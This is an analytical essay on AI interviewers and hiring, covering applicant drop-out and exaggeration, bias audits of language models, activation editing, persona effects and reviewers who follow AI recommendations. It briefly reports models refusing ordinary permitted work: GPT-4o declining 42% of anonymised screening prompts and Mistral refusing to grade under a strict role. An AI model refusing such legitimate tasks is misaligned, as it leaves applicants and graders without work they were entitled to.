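In a study where people described themselves twice, at least four days apart, Goergen and colleagues set a hypothetical hiring cutoff of 6 out of 7 for analytical approach. They report that 27% of participants would pass only if an AI assessed them. This figure overstates the AI's effect, because people's answers also vary from day to day. If answers follow a bell curve with the spread that the published results imply, about 20% would pass on one given occasion and fail on the other even if the assessor made no difference.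 The scores are also self-ratings, and few employers would hire on those.

Whether this shift favors any group is unclear. In a representative US sample of 1,166 people, it was stronger among younger participants and no longer detectable above about age 62. If that holds, younger applicants would have an advantage when applying for jobs that reward analysis and a disadvantage for jobs that reward empathy. But Goergen and colleagues tested more than a dozen traits, and only age reached significance (p = 0.03), so the age result could easily be due to chance. The University of St.Gallen warns in a press release, *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), that employers could lose diversity in thinking styles and personality. The studies did not measure who employers hired.

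Having a human make the final decision only partly removes the effect. In a study of 2,330 people, the median for the analytical attributes was 18 with an AI assessor, 20 with a human, and 19 when an AI assessed the early stages and a human made the final decision. The voice agent in the Philippine call-center experiment told applicants that a recruiter would decide, so they may have adjusted their answers less than applicants assessed only by an AI.

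### Exaggeration

In *From Opacity to Transparency*, Akshat Lakhiwal of the University of Georgia and three coauthors report eight studies of AI evaluation in interviews. Applicants who expected an algorithm to evaluate them were more stressed and embellished more than those who expected a human.

The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, which publicized the work in September 2026, reports that hundreds of online job seekers recorded answers to standard questions, such as why an employer should hire them. Applicants had admitted to exaggerating, and an analysis of the videos confirmed it. Those who defended exaggerating said they needed to do it to succeed in an unpredictable process.

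The difference disappeared when the researchers told one group that the system would analyze their facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and specific keywords, and would rate qualities such as teamwork and work style. These applicants were as honest as those who expected a human. This fits the result from Goergen and colleagues, since in both cases people were responding to a guess about what the AI would score highly.

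The AI tool scored applicants who exaggerated as highly as those who honestly described the same qualifications, while human evaluators generally marked the exaggerators down. But when evaluators could see the AI's scores, they relied on them and discounted their own judgment. A process like this rewards the applicants most willing to exaggerate, which further disadvantages those who learned not to praise themselves.

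By contrast, *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (Sakib, Rayasam and Dey, 2026) summarizes earlier findings that automated evaluation of recorded interviews tends to reduce deception, and that both AI and human raters struggle to detect it. Goergen and colleagues cite two studies by Suen and Hung, who is also a coauthor of the Georgia study, in which faking rose or fell depending on the AI's interface and on whether human interviewers had AI assistance. It is therefore too early to say that AI evaluation generally makes applicants less honest, and what employers tell applicants seems to matter a lot.

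### Who finishes a recorded interview

The best evidence on drop-out comes from a field experiment by Avery and colleagues, which separates the effect of an interview's format from the effect of being told that an AI will judge it. They advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. A control group of 667 applicants only had to click a link to confirm their interest. The researchers invited another 94 to a live Zoom interview and 2,535 to an asynchronous interview with five set questions. The live interviewer asked the same questions without follow-ups.

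In the control group, 85% continued. The figure was 68% for live interviews and 40% for recorded ones. Avery and colleagues also randomly varied whether applicants recorded audio or video, and whether the invitation said that an AI or the hiring team would evaluate them:

| Share who finished | Hiring team evaluates | AI evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| Audio recording | 44% | 42% |
| Video recording | 39% | 36% |

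Mentioning AI lowered completion by about 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Asking for video instead of audio lowered it by 6 points, which is probably a real effect. Both effects are small next to the 45-point gap between the control group and the recorded interviews, so most of the people who left were avoiding a recorded interview, whether a person or an AI would judge it.

Men and women were equally likely to continue in the control group, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to finish a recorded interview. Roughly 42% of men and 37% of women finished, an adverse impact ratio of 0.88. Avery and colleagues found no similar pattern by race.

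The recorded interviews also drove away well-qualified applicants. Among applicants with the top 10% of résumé scores, the share who continued fell from 92% to 44%. This 47-point drop is about the same as the 45-point drop among all applicants, so *Better Together* overstates the difference when it describes the loss as concentrated among the well-qualified.

To find out why people left, Avery and colleagues showed 606 people with suitable skills one of the job ads and an invitation to either a live or a recorded interview. Those with the recorded invitation guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for the live one, and considered the process less fair (6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8). They did not expect lower pay or more effort. Once the analysis accounted for participants' beliefs and attitudes, the format no longer made a significant difference. An invitation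 from an AI interviewer may look just as unselective, because an AI can phone everyone who applies.

### Does the mention of AI encourage women?

An earlier experiment suggests that applicants behave differently when they expect AI to evaluate them. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, advertised a web development job in the winter of 2021–22 and randomly told applicants that either AI software or a hiring team would evaluate them. Telling applicants that AI would evaluate them closed 36% of the gender gap in application completion, because more women and fewer men finished. Follow-up surveys suggested that this was partly due to expected bias from human evaluators.

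The paper also reports that women gained about 30 percentage points relative to men. That figure is probably a percentage rather than percentage points, because if a 30-point gain closed 36% of the gap, the original gap would have been more than 80 points.

In the newer experiment, the gap between men and women did not differ significantly across the four kinds of recorded interview. This conflicts less with the 2024 result than it seems to, because the newer experiment, with about 1,250 applicants in each group, could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more in the gender gap. Attitudes may also have changed, since ChatGPT came out between the two experiments. The mention of AI may encourage some women, but it hasn't offset the effect of the recorded format.

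Avery and her coauthors also had tech employers evaluate the applications from the 2024 study. Evaluators scored women substantially lower than men when they saw names, but scored the two groups equally when names were hidden. Showing evaluators the AI's scores also closed the gap, even with names visible. Through its combined effects on applicants and evaluators, AI raised women's representation at the 90th percentile of evaluated applicants by 160%.

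### From finishing to the shortlist

In the newer experiment, four professional recruiters and the interview platform's AI scored the same 1,019 finished interviews. The share of women at each stage shows how drop-out and scoring combine:

| Stage | Share of women |
|---|---|
| Applied | 44% |
| Finished the recorded interview | 41% |
| Top quarter according to recruiters | 37% |
| Top quarter according to the AI | 52% |
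| Top tenth according to the AI | 58% |

Among those who finished, recruiters selected women at about 0.85 times the rate of men. Multiplying this by the drop-out ratio of 0.88 gives 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule even though each stage passes on its own. The AI reversed the gap, selecting men for its top quarter at only about 0.64 times the rate of women, so an employer that used this shortlist could face a discrimination claim from men. Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented applicants made up 32% of those who finished, 30% of the recruiters' top quarter and 37% of the AI's.

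These differences don't show which shortlist was fairer, because nobody knows how good the applicants were. The AI read only transcripts, while the recruiters heard or watched the applicants and could react to their voices and faces. The recruiters also seem to have formed an impression early. Their scores for the first question correlated with their scores for each later question at more than 0.80, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI.

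Avery and colleagues argue that the AI was a better judge than the recruiters, because its scores predicted applicants' careers on LinkedIn a year later. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.2-percentage-point higher chance of a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. When the analysis included both scores, the difference between them was only borderline significant. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used this platform, so applicants with high AI scores may get jobs partly because other employers use the same AI. Getting a new job or role also doesn't show that someone does it well.

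### Leaving a live conversation

People might react differently to an AI that talks back than to a recorded interview, which has no interviewer. In Aka and colleagues' second engineering experiment, which gives the most detail on who drops out, women and applicants with more experience were less likely to finish the AI interview. Each additional year of experience raised the chance of dropping out by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Ten more years would lower completion from about 25% to 21% or 22%, which is roughly 0.86 times the original rate. Among those who finished, the AI's ranking also tended to move less experienced candidates up, so older applicants could be disadvantaged at both stages. Applicants with a bachelor's degree were 2.7 percentage points less likely to drop out.

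Together, the traits Aka and colleagues measured explained less than 1% of the variation in who left. Applicants' predicted chance of passing didn't matter either, once the analysis accounted for their résumés. The comparison group had no interview, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people were avoiding the AI or a long interview. In the call-center experiment, where everyone faced an interview, only 5% refused to continue with the AI, and 78% of those who chose between an AI and a human interviewer picked the AI. Outright aversion to AI interviewers therefore seems uncommon, at least among applicants for those jobs.

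### Do people say more to a machine?

Some people open up more when no human is listening. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), a study of AI-led research interviews, 5 of 15 participants said that talking was easier, or that they would share more, because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a paper on AI voice interviewers in research, cites a 2014 study by Lucas and colleagues that found virtual humans make people more willing to disclose things.

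Job applicants know they are being evaluated, so much of this comfort may disappear. Sakib and colleagues' summary of research on AI job interviews reports that people tend to speak less and show fewer expressions, largely because they are stressed and get no reaction. The call-center applicants covered more topics with the AI than with recruiters, but the AI was also less likely to end the call early, and covering more topics doesn't show that applicants were more candid.

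Being less candid or less expressive may hurt some applicants more than others. Sakib and colleagues analyzed 18,285 Reddit posts, comments and replies about AI interviews and also interviewed 17 people. Neurodivergent applicants described feeling excluded and shared ways of coping. About 3% of the Reddit entries were about accessibility, and 24% were about strategic self-presentation. People who post about job interviews on Reddit aren't typical applicants, so these percentages are weak evidence of how common the problems are.

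The call-center experiment changed both who asked the questions and what applicants knew about their interviewer, so it can't separate the effect of knowing the interviewer is an AI from the effect of the conversation. An employer could separate them without misleading anyone by randomly assigning a human or an AI to ask the questions, independently assigning a human or an AI to score the answers, and telling every applicant the truth about both. If older applicants dropped out more often whenever an AI did the scoring, even with a human asking the questions, the employer would know that changing the AI's conversation wouldn't stop them from dropping out.

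## Which choices about the AI's character change outcomes?

An employer that buys an AI interviewer picks the underlying model, writes instructions about the company and the role the model should play, and often chooses a voice, a name and a face. These choices and the model's training determine its character, meaning the role, tone and dispositions it shows.

An AI interviewer's character can change how the model judges an applicant and what the applicant says. Researchers have mostly tested its effect on judging, using résumés instead of interviews. The call-center experiment in the Philippines compared one voice agent with human recruiters, so it can't show whether a warmer or stricter agent would have changed who got hired.

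### Adding the company's own text

Most name audits give the model little more than a résumé. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models with prompts more like those an employer would write. Marks works at Anthropic, which makes some of the models they tested.

Researchers took 111 real résumés from IT workers, changed the name, pronouns and email address, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to three paragraphs on fair screening. In earlier experiments, instructions like these had been enough to remove racial and gender gaps.

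Karvonen and Marks found that, with a bare prompt, instructions not to discriminate were enough to keep racial gaps in interview rates below 2 percentage points in four open-weight models. They then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture copied from Meta's careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11, in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now superseded, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer with only "yes" or "no."

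Gaps reached 12 points across the tests, which also used text from General Motors and Palantir. They always favored Black over white candidates and women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. For some combinations of model, company text and instruction, interview rates differed by as much as 15 points.

Gaps of this size would matter legally. Mistral advanced about 40% of candidates in the realistic setting, so an 11-point gap around that average means about 45% of Black candidates and 34% of white candidates got an interview, an adverse impact ratio of 0.76.

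Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused the gaps, but when they deleted it, the gaps stayed about the same size. They did not find the cause, though the pass rate probably plays a part. With the bare prompt, the open-weight models advanced between 86% and 95% of candidates, which left few résumés close enough to the cutoff for a name to change the decision. In the realistic setting, Mistral's pass rate fell from 87% to 40%, which left many more borderline cases and could have exposed a preference that was already there.

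Telling the models to be selective had a similar effect. The gap with Meta's text disappeared when the models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, but it came back when the prompt added that only candidates in the top 10% should get an interview. An employer that tests its system with a lenient prompt and then tells the model to be choosy could miss this gap.

The models' explanations gave no sign of the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for any mention of race or gender and found none. They then looked closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed, and again found none. In one case, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker, though their résumés were otherwise the same. Both explanations listed a dated résumé format and a career spent in government as concerns. The model called Williams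 "interview-worthy despite some format issues" but treated the same issues as decisive for Baker.

Karvonen and Marks also took résumés without other signs of race and added membership in an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white university nearby (Georgetown or Emory). The open-weight models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges, by up to 7.6 points in one of the paper's harder settings.

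This experiment used résumés from only one field and prompts without a detailed job description, and it covered only two races and two genders.

### Words in the job ad

Employers also control the text of the job ad. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi had six small open-weight models rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. They varied the wording of the ads and explicitly stated each candidate's gender or race.

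Women averaged 6.72 points when the ads used words such as "competitive" and "decisive," and 7.53 when the ads used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive." Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for women, but the gaps between women and men were smaller. Men averaged 6.85 on the competitive ads and 7.11 on the collaborative ones, so women trailed them by 0.13 points on the first kind and led by 0.42 on the second.

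The results for race need the same care. Ads that asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style lowered Black candidates' scores by 2.2 points and white candidates' scores by 1.0, compared with ads that stressed equal opportunity. Black candidates had started much higher, though:

| Wording of the ad | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 8.45 | 8.38 | 8.26 | 7.16 |
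| Cultural fit | 6.25 | 6.41 | 6.69 | 6.16 |

White candidates had the lowest average score under both kinds of ad. The cultural-fit wording mostly removed an advantage that the other wording gave minority candidates. An employer that rewrites its ads to sound more inclusive may therefore widen the gap in its model's scores, in the same direction Karvonen and Marks found.

These models are small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and stating race outright is a much stronger signal than a name. The size of the gaps probably doesn't carry over to the models that AI interviewers use.

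### Telling a newer model to ignore names

Some newer models showed no significant gap in Gao and colleagues' name audit. But the prompts contained little more than a job title, so the audit doesn't show whether adding company text would bring a gap back.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the Japanese test of five models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, provides the most recent evidence on instructions. The prompts named a fictional employer and asked for scores on a ten-point scale, including one for fit with Japanese workplace culture. Female names raised the overall score by 0.16 points on average. The researchers then told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and judge only skills, experience and achievements.

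This hardly helped. The table gives the standardized gap for four of the models. The standardized gap is the average difference between female and male versions divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 | 0.13 |

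Deleting the name worked much better, removing nearly the whole gap. But GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the prompts in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder. Software that records a refusal as a missing or low score would reject those applicants for a reason unrelated to them.

Deleting names also hides less about applicants in an interview than in a résumé, because their answers are full of the kind of personal details that revealed gender and ethnicity in the test by Tan and colleagues.

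### Editing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks tried a different remedy, changing the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in these activations, roughly as north is a direction on a map. How far a text's activations lie along a direction indicates how strongly the concept is present.

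To find the direction for race, Karvonen and Marks ran the model on invented decision scenarios, some about white people and some about Black people. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They divided each number by its usual spread so that a few noisy numbers wouldn't dominate. They did the same for gender.

Next, they found the neutral point, which is halfway between the two groups' averages along the direction. While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves every activation to that point:

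new activation = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v·u is how far the activation lies along the direction, and b is the neutral point. Suppose texts about white people average 9 along the race direction and texts about Black people average 5. Then b is 7, and the edit sets every candidate's value to 7. The edit doesn't change anything at right angles to the direction, so the model can still use the rest of the résumé.

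When Karvonen and Marks set the value to zero instead of the midpoint in early tests, the two Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers. In the example above, zero would be far from the value of any real text, and the later layers may not process it properly.

The edit cut gaps on all four open-weight models to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 points in all of them, including those with company text and a strict selection rule. It also worked on the college test, even though the direction came from scenarios unrelated to colleges. This is good evidence that the models were reacting to race and not to some other difference between the universities.

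General ability fell only slightly in two of the models, which lost less than half a point on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 points and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7.

The edit also changed how many candidates passed. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B advanced 54% of candidates before the edit and 67% after it, while Mistral's rate fell from 40% to 33%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain Gemma's 13-point rise. Closing a 12-point gap by raising white candidates to the Black candidates' rate would raise the overall rate by only six points, and closing a smaller gender gap would add less than six more. An employer using this method would need to reset its cutoff afterward.

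Most employers couldn't use this method because it requires access to the model's internals. A vendor running an open-weight model could use it, as could developers such as OpenAI or Google, but a company that sends transcripts to someone else's model can't. Nobody has shown yet that it works on an interview transcript or a voice recording, where signs of race and gender are spread across the whole conversation. The published test also covers only Black and white candidates, so it doesn't show whether the method works for the groups that speech recognition serves worst.

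### A regular recruiter or a senior expert

Developers often begin a prompt by giving the model a role, such as "you are an experienced recruiter." Keita and colleagues tested whether the role affects bias by having each of the five models in their salary audit play two roles, one at a time. The "regular recruiter" had 4 to 10 years of experience, relied on intuition under time pressure and had no training in avoiding bias. The "senior HR expert" had 10 to 25 years of experience, used standardized frameworks and had formal ethics or fairness training.

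The male versions got higher salary estimates in all ten pairings of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The table shows that premium for each role and the change in average salary when the senior expert replaced the regular recruiter.

| Model | Male premium, regular recruiter | Male premium, senior expert | Change in average salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4% | 1.0% | +3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.2% | 1.0% | −0.4% |
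| DeepSeek | 2.3% | 2.0% | +4.8% |
| Llama | 2.2% | 2.8% | +7.2% |
| Mistral | 2.1% | 2.6% | −9.4% |

The senior expert role reduced the premium in three models and increased it in two, but only the change for GPT-3.5 was clearly more than chance. The role made more difference when Keita and colleagues told the models to base the salary on the name, or on the name and pronouns. It then narrowed the gap by $250 to $1,004 for GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek and Mistral, and widened it by $812 to $992 for Llama.

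Describing fairness training in the prompt doesn't reliably make a model fairer, and it can have a much larger effect on the average salary offered, which the employer may not be monitoring. In four of the five models, the role changed the average salary two to four times as much as gender did. An employer that rewrote its prompt halfway through a hiring campaign could offer later candidates several thousand dollars more or less than earlier ones.

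In their smaller experiment, which separated names from descriptive words, a male name, title and pronouns raised the senior expert's estimate in only one of four models, Llama, compared with three for the regular recruiter. Switching from the regular recruiter to the senior expert reduced the effect from 1.5% to 0.5% in DeepSeek and from 1.2% to 0.5% in Mistral, but increased it from 1.3% to 2.0% in Llama. The senior role may make some models less sensitive to names, but the measured effects are too imprecise to conclude more.

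The models are old, and the roles weren't always tested under the same conditions. For example, nearly half of Mistral's salary estimates as the senior expert came from a separate run on different equipment, which may explain part of its 9.4% drop.

Keita and colleagues point out that the male premium need not contradict the preference for women that Karvonen and Marks found, because that study measured interview decisions, not salaries.

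### Strict and lenient scorers

Some vendors let employers choose how demanding the AI interviewer is. Nobody seems to have tested strict and lenient versions on the same applicants, but researchers have tested strict and lenient models as graders.

The role assigned to an AI can have a large and unpredictable effect. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) had Mistral Small 24B grade 570 pieces of student work from computer-science exams. On average, its grades were 2.4 points too low in a neutral role and 3.6 points too high in a lenient one. In a strict role, the model refused to grade, which left its scores 26 points too low. With a differently structured prompt and a sample of 100, the model did grade in a strict role, and its scores were only 2.3 points too low.

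*SLMJury* (2026) found that role instructions had little effect on the better graders. The graders were models that judged whether a solution was correct. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by about 10% under a lenient role, because the model began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. Phi-4-mini's fell by about 12% under a strict role, because the model changed verdicts that had been right. Across six roles, the accuracy of the best grader, Qwen3-14B, varied by less than a tenth of a percent. A vendor could check whether roles affect its grader by scoring one set of transcripts under several roles and comparing the results.

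Correct solutions are easier to recognize than good interview answers, so even the better models may be less stable as interviewers. A strict role can also penalize applicants for gaps in the interviewer's questions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) used a strict role for grading Korean essays that told the model to assume flaws and to give 3 out of 5 or less wherever it found no specific evidence of a strength. That rule is reasonable for an essay because the writer chose what to include, but in an interview the evidence may be missing because the AI never asked for it.

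Even a strict scorer that lowers everyone's score equally can increase adverse impact. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve, one group averages a quarter of a standard deviation below another, and the cutoff stays fixed:

| Scorer | First group advancing | Second group advancing | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 72% | 0.90 |
| Neutral | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| Strict | 10% | 6% | 0.63 |

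The gap in ratings is the same in all three rows. It matters more when few people pass because, when scores follow a bell curve, lowering them slightly removes a larger share of the people above a high cutoff. An employer that advances a fixed number of the top-scoring applicants avoids this problem, because lowering every score equally doesn't change the ranking.

### The model that wrote the résumé

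Choosing a model also means choosing which writing it prefers. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether models prefer text they wrote themselves, using 2,245 résumés that people wrote before chatbots were common. Each model wrote a new opening summary based on the rest of the résumé, then chose between its own summary and the human one.

Xu and colleagues measured self-preference as the share of choices that went to the model's own summary minus the share that went to the human one. After adjusting for length, tone, vocabulary and other features of the text, they found a self-preference of 67 to 82 percentage points in the larger models. GPT-4o had the highest, at 82, which means it would pick its own summary about 91% of the time. They also had 18 people judge some of the pairs. Even when the people thought the human summary was better, the models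 consistently picked their own.

In a simulated hiring process, Xu and colleagues had each model fill four interview slots from ten résumés. Five résumés had summaries written by humans, and the other five had summaries the model wrote for the same candidates. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

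"Self-preference" may be too narrow a name for this bias. When models compared their own summaries with those of other models, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own, and Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference after adjustment. Much of the bias against human writing could therefore be a general preference for chatbot writing. If so, applicants would gain from using almost any good chatbot, whichever model the employer uses. This fits Privacy International's finding that two hiring platforms scored CVs written by ChatGPT above the candidates' own.

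The models had to pick a winner each time. The Australian résumé audit showed that forced choices can turn a slight preference into a large gap. The models also read only the summaries, which leave more room for style than a list of jobs does.

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the models' self-preference. Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced Llama's self-preference from 79 points to 30, but GPT-4o's only from 82 to 61. Having each model vote alongside two very small models that showed little self-preference worked better, reducing it to between 23 and 30 points for all three models they tried.

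Most of the improvement reported for the vote could come from added noise. If the two small models chose at random, both would pick the AI's summary a quarter of the time, and both would pick the human's a quarter of the time. The large model would decide the other half of the time, so the self-preference would fall from 82 points to 41. An employer would therefore need to check that the panel still picks good candidates.

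Nobody has run this experiment on interviews. If the bias carries over, it would favor applicants who memorize or read out a chatbot's answers over those who answer in their own words. Applicants would struggle to avoid it because they usually don't know which model the employer uses.

### A face like the applicant's

The AI's character could also matter through how applicants react to it. Three recent experiments varied the interviewer's appearance or manner. None scored how well people answered, so they are mainly evidence about impressions.

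*Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic study. It recruited 215 people in the UK, Germany and the United States for a simulated interview for a customer-support job. A lifelike avatar asked four questions by voice and could respond to the answers and ask for clarification. The avatar was a Black or white man or woman, and all four versions used the same voice settings. It matched the participant's race and gender, only one of the two, or neither. After about three minutes of interview, the avatar rejected everyone with the same message.

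Matching the avatar's race to the participant's made no difference to trust, which participants rated after the interview and before the rejection. After the rejection, people whose avatar was of a different race were more likely to think their ethnicity had affected how the interviewer treated them. They averaged 2.19 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.82 for those with an avatar of their own race. Both averages are on the "disagree" side of the scale.

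Ratings of whether the outcome was fair followed a stranger pattern:

| What the avatar shared with the participant | Fairness of the outcome (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Race and gender | 2.92 |
| Gender only | 2.64 |
| Race only | 2.62 |
| Neither | 2.90 |

People who shared one trait with the avatar felt the least fairly treated. Lau and colleagues suggest that a partial match invites closer scrutiny, but they started from the theory that people favor those like them and did not predict this result.

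These findings could well be due to chance. The paper reports 24 tests of whether matching mattered, covering trust, perceived bias, fairness, the tone of people's answers and where they looked. Four were significant, with p-values between 0.027 and 0.038, when about one would be expected by luck. None would survive a correction for the number of tests. Some effect of appearance is plausible, but any one of these findings could easily fail to replicate.

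The analysis of matching also pools Black and white participants, though a Black applicant with a white interviewer may react very differently from a white applicant with a Black interviewer, especially after a rejection.

During the interview, people looked more intently at the face of an avatar of a different race, and they used slightly more positive words when the avatar matched only their race. Neither result shows that they gave better or worse answers. Feelings about fairness that arise after a rejection can't affect the interview itself, but they could affect whether someone applies again or files a complaint.

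Lau and colleagues cite a study by Heo and others in which the gender of a chatbot's voice affected applicants' language and confidence.

Giving each applicant an avatar of the same race and gender comes close to the different treatment that discrimination law forbids, and there is little evidence that it helps. Black avatars also got somewhat better ratings than white ones, regardless of who was being interviewed. Participants trusted the Black avatars' competence more (5.64 compared with 5.28 out of 7) and were more willing to be interviewed by an AI again. An employer that doesn't need an avatar can avoid any effect of the face by using only a voice.

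### Supportive, challenging and warm

An interviewer's tone seems more likely than its face to affect answers. In the Princeton experiments of the 1970s, applicants seemed more nervous and less suitable for the job when interviewers treated them coldly.

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Interview Stress*, tried something similar with a small humanoid robot. They gave 28 Chinese students a mock interview of six to eight minutes for a summer internship. The robot, whose words came from a chatbot, was supportive with half the students, praising their answers, and challenging with the rest, giving replies such as "What do you mean? Don't be ambiguous."

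Students found the supportive robot much warmer (5.39 compared with 3.07 out of 7). They also found the interview less demanding and felt less watched. Anxiety and confidence in their interview skills did not differ significantly between the groups. But with 14 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect on anxiety.

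For half the students, the robot also nodded and looked at them while they spoke, with a researcher triggering the movements by hand. This made the supportive robot feel more present and the challenging one feel less present. The result is based on seven students per combination and has a p-value of 0.045. If it holds up, designers need to judge a friendly gesture together with the words that go with it.

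*The impact of competence and warmth on reactions* (Formosa, Bankins and colleagues, 2025) had a much larger sample (1,067 people) but no live interview. Participants read descriptions of an interview in which the interviewer was a human or an AI, warm or cold, and competent or not. They rated the human interviewers higher overall, but rated some of the better AI interviews above the worse human ones. Warmth affected their ratings more than competence did. People may behave differently in a real interview for a job they want.

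An interviewer's tone matters for bias if it helps or hurts some groups more than others. A human interviewer may be warm with one applicant and curt with the next. An AI interviewer that kept the same tone with everyone would remove that source of unequal treatment, but a model that adapts its replies to each applicant might not. None of the three experiments tested this. Even a constant tone could have unequal effects if, for example, a challenging interviewer unsettled second-language speakers more than native speakers.

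An employer could test whether tone affects groups differently by randomly assigning applicants to a supportive or a neutral AI interviewer and having recruiters score the transcripts without knowing which interviewer each applicant had. To detect a tone that lowers one group's scores by 0.2 standard deviations more than another's, the employer would need about 780 applicants in each of the four combinations of group and tone, or roughly 3,100 in total. The Philippine recruitment firm received that many applications about every four days.

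## Do human reviewers and audits catch the bias?

In one survey, 80% of organizations using AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). Human review protects applicants only if reviewers notice when the AI is wrong. Audits can catch what reviewers miss, but averaging the results can hide the differences auditors are looking for.

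### Reviewers who follow the AI

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave people hiring recommendations from a simulated AI whose racial bias the researchers controlled. They had usable data from 528 of the 575 people they recruited in the United States through Prolific. Each person screened applicants for four jobs, either all well paid, such as nurse practitioner, or all low paid, such as housekeeper. For each job, they had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview.

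Two of the five candidates were white men, and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men. Separate raters had judged these four about equally qualified. The fifth clearly lacked the qualifications, and the researchers discarded any trial in which someone picked him. In the remaining trials, people chose three of the four qualified candidates, so the outcome of interest was the race of the one left out.

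Participants evaluated candidates for the first job without AI. For the other three, they saw three kinds of AI recommendations in random order: one candidate of each race, a moderate lean toward one race, and both candidates of one race with neither of the other. The moderate bias copied the preferences of the embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had audited. For some participants, the bias matched a common stereotype by favoring white candidates for well-paid jobs, while for others it was reversed. The table shows the results for the well-paid jobs, and its last column gives the adverse impact ratio for whichever group did worse.

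| AI's recommendations | White share of the AI's picks | Chance that people picked both white candidates | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% | 0.99 |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 0.98 |
| Moderately favor white candidates | 74% | 75% | 0.71 |
| Moderately favor the others | 26% | 25% | 0.71 |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% | 0.58 |
| Only the others | 0% | 9% | 0.57 |

The often-quoted figure of 90% is the chance that people chose both of the candidates the AI recommended when it was completely biased. When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from its own. For low-paid jobs, the chance under complete bias was similar, at about 85%.

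The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants could use the AI's recommendation to break the tie without choosing someone worse. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show that reviewers would follow a recommendation to hire someone clearly worse. Participants also had no stake in the hire, and in 15% of the original trials they picked the unqualified man, which suggests that many were rushing. Few were professional recruiters, though people with more hiring experience did not decide differently.

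The simulated bias was also larger than most audits find in newer models. In the test with Meta's company text, Mistral advanced about 45% of Black candidates and 34% of white ones. With equal numbers of Black and white applicants, 57% of those it advanced would be Black, well below the 74% in the moderate condition. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reviewers pass on bias in the recommendations they see, but weak evidence of how large that bias usually is.

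### What made reviewers more independent

In a study by Wilson and colleagues, half the participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates. This sorting task, which employers sometimes use in bias training, measures how quickly someone links, for example, white faces with high status. People who took it first were about 13% more likely to pick candidates who went against the stereotype.

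I would not buy the training on this evidence. None of the individual before-and-after comparisons was statistically significant. The test also seems to have changed whom people picked in general, since Wilson and colleagues report no significant change in how closely they followed the AI.

Participants' opinion of the AI mattered more, but its effect depended on the direction of the bias. Among those who said the AI's recommendations were unimportant to them, total bias in the stereotypical direction shifted choices by only 4 points on average, while the same bias in the opposite direction shifted them by 49 points. People seem to resist a bias they have learned to expect, but few recruiters have learned to expect an AI that marks down hedged answers or prefers text written by a chatbot.

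Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* uses the same experiment to argue that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short. They do if the human is the only safeguard, but removing the reviewer would be worse. None of the 40 works Zhao and Wei coded for their review establishes that an AI can safely make the final employment decision.

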